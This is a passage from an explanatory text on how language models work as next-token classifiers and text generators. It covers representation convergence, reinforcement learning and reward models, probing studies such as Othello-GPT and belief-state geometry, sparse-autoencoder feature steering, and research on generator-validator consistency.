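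*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers don't agree on what the networks converge to. Much of the disagreement in 2026 is about how to measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adjusted similarity scores to remove the effect of chance. Neighbour overlap still grew with model size after this correction, but a measure based on the similarities between all pairs of items mostly did not. The paper therefore limits the claim of convergence to local neighbourhoods and calls this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

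*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes that conclusion. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 24-layer networks have 576, so larger networks have more chances of a high score. Researchers need to correct for this, but the paper shows that the correction can remove the growth in the measure based on all pairs. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge in their overall structure.

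Neighbour overlap has its own weakness, because it falls sharply when researchers use more items. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of this drop to the test becoming stricter. The ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 items are the closest 1%, while among a million they are the closest 0.001%, so the larger test also requires agreement about much finer differences. Some have concluded from the drop that networks share only coarse structure.

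*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) measured global structure with a spanning tree, which connects all the items using the shortest total length of links. Capable networks increasingly agreed on these links too, but agreed much less when the test also required the distances to match. They may agree that a husky is closer to a wolf than to a teapot without agreeing on how much closer. The agreement on links is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems, because a spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. *From Plato to Aristotle* measured both and found that agreement on the tree mostly reflects agreement on nearest neighbours.

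A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one network could fail completely on another, even if the distances between items were identical in both. Rotating all of a network's activations preserves those distances but changes the direction that stands for depth or for "dog". The sparse autoencoders trained on SDXL Turbo also worked on SDXL, probably because Turbo was made from SDXL and kept most of its directions. For a generator and a recogniser trained separately, researchers would first have to learn a translation between the two sets of activations, as REPA does with its small network h.

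## Language models as classifiers and generators of text

Image generators and image recognisers are usually separate networks, but a language model classifies and generates text with the same parameters. At each step, it classifies the preceding text by which token is likely to come next, assigning a probability to every possible token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the model's probability for the whole text.

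### A classifier at every step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it turns the text so far into a representation and multiplies that by a matrix to get one logit for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The model is therefore an ordinary discriminative classifier whose input is the preceding text and whose classes are the possible next tokens.

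The chain rule of probability combines these classifications into a probability for the whole text. For three words,

p(w₁, w₂, w₃) = p(w₁) · p(w₂|w₁) · p(w₃|w₁, w₂)

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define a language model by such a product, with a softmax for each factor. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "dog" 0.01 after "The", and "barked" 0.05 after "The dog". The text "The dog barked" then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 20,000. If "sang" has a probability of 0.0001 in the last position, "The dog sang" has a probability of one in ten million. (A special token for the end of the text lets the model compare texts of different lengths.)

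A language model is trained with the same cross-entropy loss as an image classifier. For "The dog barked", the losses at the three steps are 2.3, 4.6 and 3.0. Their sum, 9.9, is the negative log probability of the whole text. Training the classifier to reduce its loss at each step is therefore maximum-likelihood training of a generative model. JEM needed a second objective and an approximate sampler to learn a density, because summing over all possible images is infeasible. A language model needs neither, because it only has to sum over its vocabulary at each step.

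In JEM, the overall level of the logits determines how probable the input is. A language model instead gets the probability of the text so far from its predictions at earlier steps, so adding the same function of that text to every next-token logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The gradient of a single next-token logit is therefore as ambiguous as it is in an ordinary image classifier.

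### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text in this way, which they call pretraining. Most then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the objective as

max over θ of E[ r(x, o) ]

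where x is a prompt, o is a response drawn from the model and r is the reward. A model trained like this is a policy, a rule for choosing what to do. Pretraining fits the model to text that people wrote, but this objective contains no such text.

Suppose a pretrained model gives three answers to a question with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the answers earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The policy with the highest expected reward always gives the first answer. The second answer's probability, which was an estimate of how often it appears in text like the training data, is no longer an estimate, because it falls from 30% to 0% only as a result of the first answer's higher reward.

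Developers often add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the pretrained model. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its pretrained probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. With β = 0.1, the three answers get probabilities of about 84%, 16% and almost zero. These probabilities depend on both how likely the pretrained model was to give an answer and how well that answer scores.

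The policy can still generate text and, by the chain rule, assign every text a probability. But a low probability may now mean either that a text is rare or that further training discouraged it. The pretrained model is therefore a better measure of how typical a text is.

### Three ways to get a label

Suppose a researcher wants a language model to classify the film review "The plot dragged" as positive or negative. The researcher can add a classification head, a small layer that turns the model's final representation into one logit per label, and train it on labelled reviews. The researcher can also put the review and a question in the prompt and let the model write "negative". Both methods estimate p(y|x), although the second produces the label by generating text.

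The remaining option is to use the model as a generative classifier in Ng and Jordan's sense. The researcher writes the label first, as in "A negative review:", and computes the probability of the review that follows. Suppose that in the review "The plot dragged", the words "The" and "plot" have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.02 after either label, while "dragged" has 0.03 after "negative" and 0.003 after "positive". Only "dragged" distinguishes the labels, and it makes the review ten times as probable under the negative one. If the labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives "negative" a probability of 91%.

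The choice between these methods can change which evidence determines the label. In the CivilComments experiment, only the classifier that compared the probability of the comment under each label did not rely on the misleading cue. Kasa and colleagues found that the best method depends on the model's size and the amount of data. Reinforcement learning probably harms the generative classifier most, because that classifier must estimate the probability of text someone else wrote.

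In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers: Rethinking MLLMs for Action Understanding*, Pang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) borrow Ng and Jordan's title but compare a classification head with a written answer. They used multimodal models, which accept video as well as text, to recognise actions such as "add onion". On a set of instructional videos, a 1-billion-parameter model with a classification head identified 64.1% of the steps, while an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out the labels identified 61.3%.

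To find the cause, Pang and colleagues changed the tokens that spell the labels. The table gives results for the smaller model on kitchen videos with about 3,600 kinds of action. The F1 score is high when the model finds most of the actions and raises few false alarms.

| How the model gives its answer | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Writes the label in ordinary tokens | 16.7 |
| Same, with each token replaced by a random one, consistently across labels | 16.8 |
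| Same, with a different random replacement in each label | 23.0 |
| Writes one new token that stands for the whole label | 23.3 |
| Classification head | 23.2 |

Removing the overlap between labels closed the gap, but removing the meaning of the tokens made no difference. If this model confuses "add sugar" with "add meat", this may be because the labels share a token, not because it represents the two actions similarly.

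In another experiment, they trained a model to write the labels, froze it, and then trained only a head and one extra input token. This reached an F1 score of 9.3, well below the 16.7 that a model gets by writing its answers. The model could evidently use the information when it wrote, but the head could not easily read it, so a low probe score doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

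The rewards for reinforcement learning often come from another language model, called a reward model, which developers train on pairs of responses that people have compared. Here too there is a choice between a head and a written answer. A scalar reward model uses a head that outputs a single number, and training minimises

−log σ( r(x, better response) − r(x, worse response) )

where σ turns a difference in score into a probability. As with logits, only the differences between scores matter.

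A generative reward model receives two responses and writes which is better, often after giving reasons. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the single opaque score as a weakness of scalar reward models. Written reasons are easier to understand than a score, but they may be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its judgment.

Wang and colleagues trained a generative and a discriminative reward model from the same language model on the same data. The generative model was much better at ranking responses, but most of its advantage disappeared when it supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. The training algorithm requires a number for each response, and researchers usually use the probability that the model assigns to the token naming that response as the better one. Once the model has written out its reasons, this probability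 tends to be close to 0 or 1, so a slight improvement can get the same reward as a large one. Wang and colleagues instead had the model compare the responses in pairs and based each response's reward on its number of wins. This raised the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

Razin and colleagues studied a type that needs neither a head nor a written verdict. An implicit reward model compares a trained language model π with a frozen reference copy:

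r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where y is now a response. Direct Discriminative Optimization builds its discriminator for images from the same kind of ratio. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained implicit models and models with heads to prefer statements of agreement over statements of disagreement. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the models with heads were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

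Razin and colleagues attribute this to heads learning from the representation, in which sentences with similar meanings tend to be close together, while implicit models learn through the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning. With real preference data, heads again did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed, for instance from general chat to mathematics or code.

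### Does a language model represent what produced the text?

A model could predict text by memorising which words tend to follow which, or by representing the process that produced the text. It is hard to test which method a model uses on ordinary text, because nobody can fully describe what produced a newspaper article. Researchers have therefore trained models on artificial texts produced by a known process.

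In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves (such as "C5") from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and every move has to trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

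They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so they got wrong when trained on an untrained network's activations. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues intervened:

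1. Choose a position and a disc to flip.
2. Adjust the activations in the middle and later layers along the probe's gradient, until the probe reads the disc as flipped.
3. Compare the moves that the model now predicts with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal predictions and missed moves.

The average number of errors per position fell from 2.68 for the model's original predictions to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data contained no such boards, so these results are strong evidence that the model computes legal moves from a representation of the board.

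Li and colleagues' conclusion that the representation was nonlinear depended on what their probes were trained to predict. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work if they label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. The model predicts moves for both players, and this coding lets it use the same computation for each. A disc's colour depends on whose disc it is and whose turn it is, a combination that a linear probe can't compute. With the new labels, adding a single direction to the activations was enough to change the model's representation of a square. So when a probe fails, the information may still be there in terms that the researcher didn't think of.

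*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the methods of both earlier studies. It repeats the test with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and still claims to find more direct evidence that the models represent the board.

In Othello the moves so far determine the board exactly. With most texts, a reader has to guess what the source is doing. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied artificial sources that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for every hidden state, called its belief state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each token:

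new belief in state j = Σᵢ (old belief in state i) · p(token, j | i) / p(token)

Suppose a source endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and an observer starts watching at an unknown point. After "0 1", the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After "1 0", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next token has a 50% chance of being 0, but the token after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25% chance in the second. The observer's belief states therefore differ even though they give the same prediction for the next token.

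Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a source with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. They then used linear regression to map the model's activations to those states. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). So training the model to classify the next token led it to represent differences that matter only for later tokens.

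The regression needed the combined activations of all the layers. Shai and colleagues expected that the last layer might lose these differences, since it only has to produce the next token. A researcher who probed only that layer could conclude that the model had never represented them.

As with any probe, the regression alone doesn't show that the model uses the belief states. Both lines of work also involve small worlds with exact rules. Nobody knows the hidden states behind English text, so nobody can calculate the ideal belief state and check whether a large language model represents it.

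### What activates a feature and what it does

Each activation in a language model depends on the text so far and influences the text to come. A feature therefore recognises the inputs that activate it and also makes certain tokens more likely. The object units in a GAN's generator do not recognise anything in this sense, because the generator never receives an image.

Most feature labels describe only what a feature recognises, because they are based on the inputs that activate it most. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) adds two ways to describe what a feature helps produce. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that produces the logits and lists the tokens with the highest resulting values. The other amplifies the feature while the model processes ordinary text and records which logits change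 most.

One feature was most active on sentences about competition in business, but it promoted the word "war". Together, these observations suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation would show alone.

Across several models, descriptions based on inputs were better at predicting what would activate a feature, and those based on outputs were better at predicting what amplifying it would do. The differences were as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of description usually gave the best results on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the descriptions of 100 sparse autoencoder features by hand:

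| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output description is a broader version of the input description | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so mismatches may be more common among features in general.

A feature's effect on the model's output can also help researchers find inputs that activate it. Up to 29% of the features in some sparse autoencoders are "dead", meaning that no text in the researchers' collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts using the tokens that such features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, but only 9.1% of those in the layers' own outputs.

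The difference matters most for steering, which means amplifying a feature during generation to push the text towards a topic. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives features of Google's Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a token on the list.

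Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. The first was typical of early layers and the second of late ones. A feature in layer 8 that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.822 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it a little did nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808, and amplifying it made the model write fluently about a girl's hair. Its input score of 0 means only that the tokens that activate it most aren't words for hair. It may be active just before such a word is due.

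In a standard steering test on layer 20 of the larger model, discarding features with low output scores raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546. Arad and colleagues describe their improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing it with lower scores published earlier. Compared with their own unfiltered features, the gain was 1.9-fold in layer 20 and 1.2-fold in layer 31. Asking for the topic in the prompt scored 1.075, about twice the best score from steering with these features.

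Later work also finds that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour doesn't give the best steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how much amplification a feature needs from how close its direction is to those of other features. The rank correlations reached up to 0.55 in absolute value. In one of their models, Qwen3-8B, this closeness predicted only whether a feature could steer at all.

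A feature can promote a behavior, such as declining to answer, as well as a particular word. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who did the Dallas experiment, traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about people. Features that make it decline are active by default, but a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model gave a made-up answer about Batkin.

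A researcher who looked only at the inputs might label such a feature "famous people", but it lets the model answer whether or not the model has the right information. This suggests that language models sometimes invent facts because a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model can't recall the particular fact.

### Generating an answer and judging it

A language model can give inconsistent answers to the same question asked in two ways. The probability of "15" after "what is 7+8?" and the probability of "True" after "7+8=15, True or False?" are predictions about two different texts. Training fits each to data, but neither the chain rule nor the loss requires them to be consistent.

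Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that in September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked "what is 7+8" but "False" when asked "7+8=15, True or False". They measured how often a model's judgements match its answers. A model that always approved its own answers would appear perfectly consistent, so on some tasks they asked for a wrong answer half of the time and checked whether the model then rejected it. On other tasks, the model had to pick its answer from two options in random order.

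Random judgements would agree with a model's own answers 50% of the time. GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time, GPT-4 75.8%, and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, 59.9%. These figures don't show whether the answer or the judgement was wrong, because a model that correctly rejects its own bad answer also counts as inconsistent. Training Alpaca only on cases where its answer and judgement agreed raised its consistency to 93%. This training used no labelled data, and it also improved both the answers and the judgements.

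*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2023) compared language models with people at writing responses and at picking the correct response from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote acceptable responses more often than people did but was worse at picking the correct one. GPT-4 chose the right summary of an article every time when the wrong options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people remained accurate.

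West and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to generate may not depend on understanding, but the two tests they compare are not equally strict. Raters can accept any adequate summary, while a multiple-choice answer has to be the one listed as correct, which is harder to pick when the alternatives are subtle. Their stronger evidence is the finding that people coped with those alternatives and GPT-4 did not, rather than the comparison between writing and choosing.

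Part of the disagreement between a model's answers and its judgements comes from how researchers measure it. A model should approve of both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the name for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but it should write the common term more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this with the score

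log p(answer | request for a correct answer) − log p(answer | request for an incorrect answer)

The two terms might have probabilities of 40% and 2% when the prompt asks for a correct answer, and 0.4% and 0.02% when it asks for an incorrect one. Both are then 100 times as likely in the first case, so they get the same score. A version that needs less computation subtracts the log-probability of the answer without any question.

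The correction that takes less compute raised the correlation between Gemma 2's answers and its judgements from 0.32 to 0.50 when the task was to name members of a category such as birds. On Python problems, however, it lowered the correlation for the newer Gemma 4 from 0.34 to 0.22. Training Gemma 4 so that the corrected score ranked programs in the same order as its own judgements raised the correlation to 0.76, compared with 0.29 for ordinary training on the labelled programs. Rodriguez and colleagues tested fixed sets of answers, so these gains don't show that the model's first answer to a new problem improves.

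In an extreme case, a model can judge answers accurately without being able to generate correct ones. Razin and colleagues trained an implicit reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. The model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but never generated a correct one. This is possible because the reward depends on the ratio of a route's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises the probability of a correct route from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ and lowers that of an incorrect one from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²¹, their rewards differ clearly, but the model will practically never generate either route.

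More recent models also tend to judge better than they generate, though this depends on the task. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on very difficult mathematics, three leading models judged the steps in their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models are better at judging a given answer than at listing all the acceptable ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models are reliably better at judging a fact than at generating it only within a certain range of exposure to that fact in training.

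None of this contradicts West and colleagues, who asked whether models judge text as well as people with similar writing ability. A model can judge better than it generates and still judge worse than those people. Judging also gets harder as the generating model improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as both generators and judges and found that judges missed more of the errors made by stronger models, whose wrong solutions tend to follow consistently from an early mistake.
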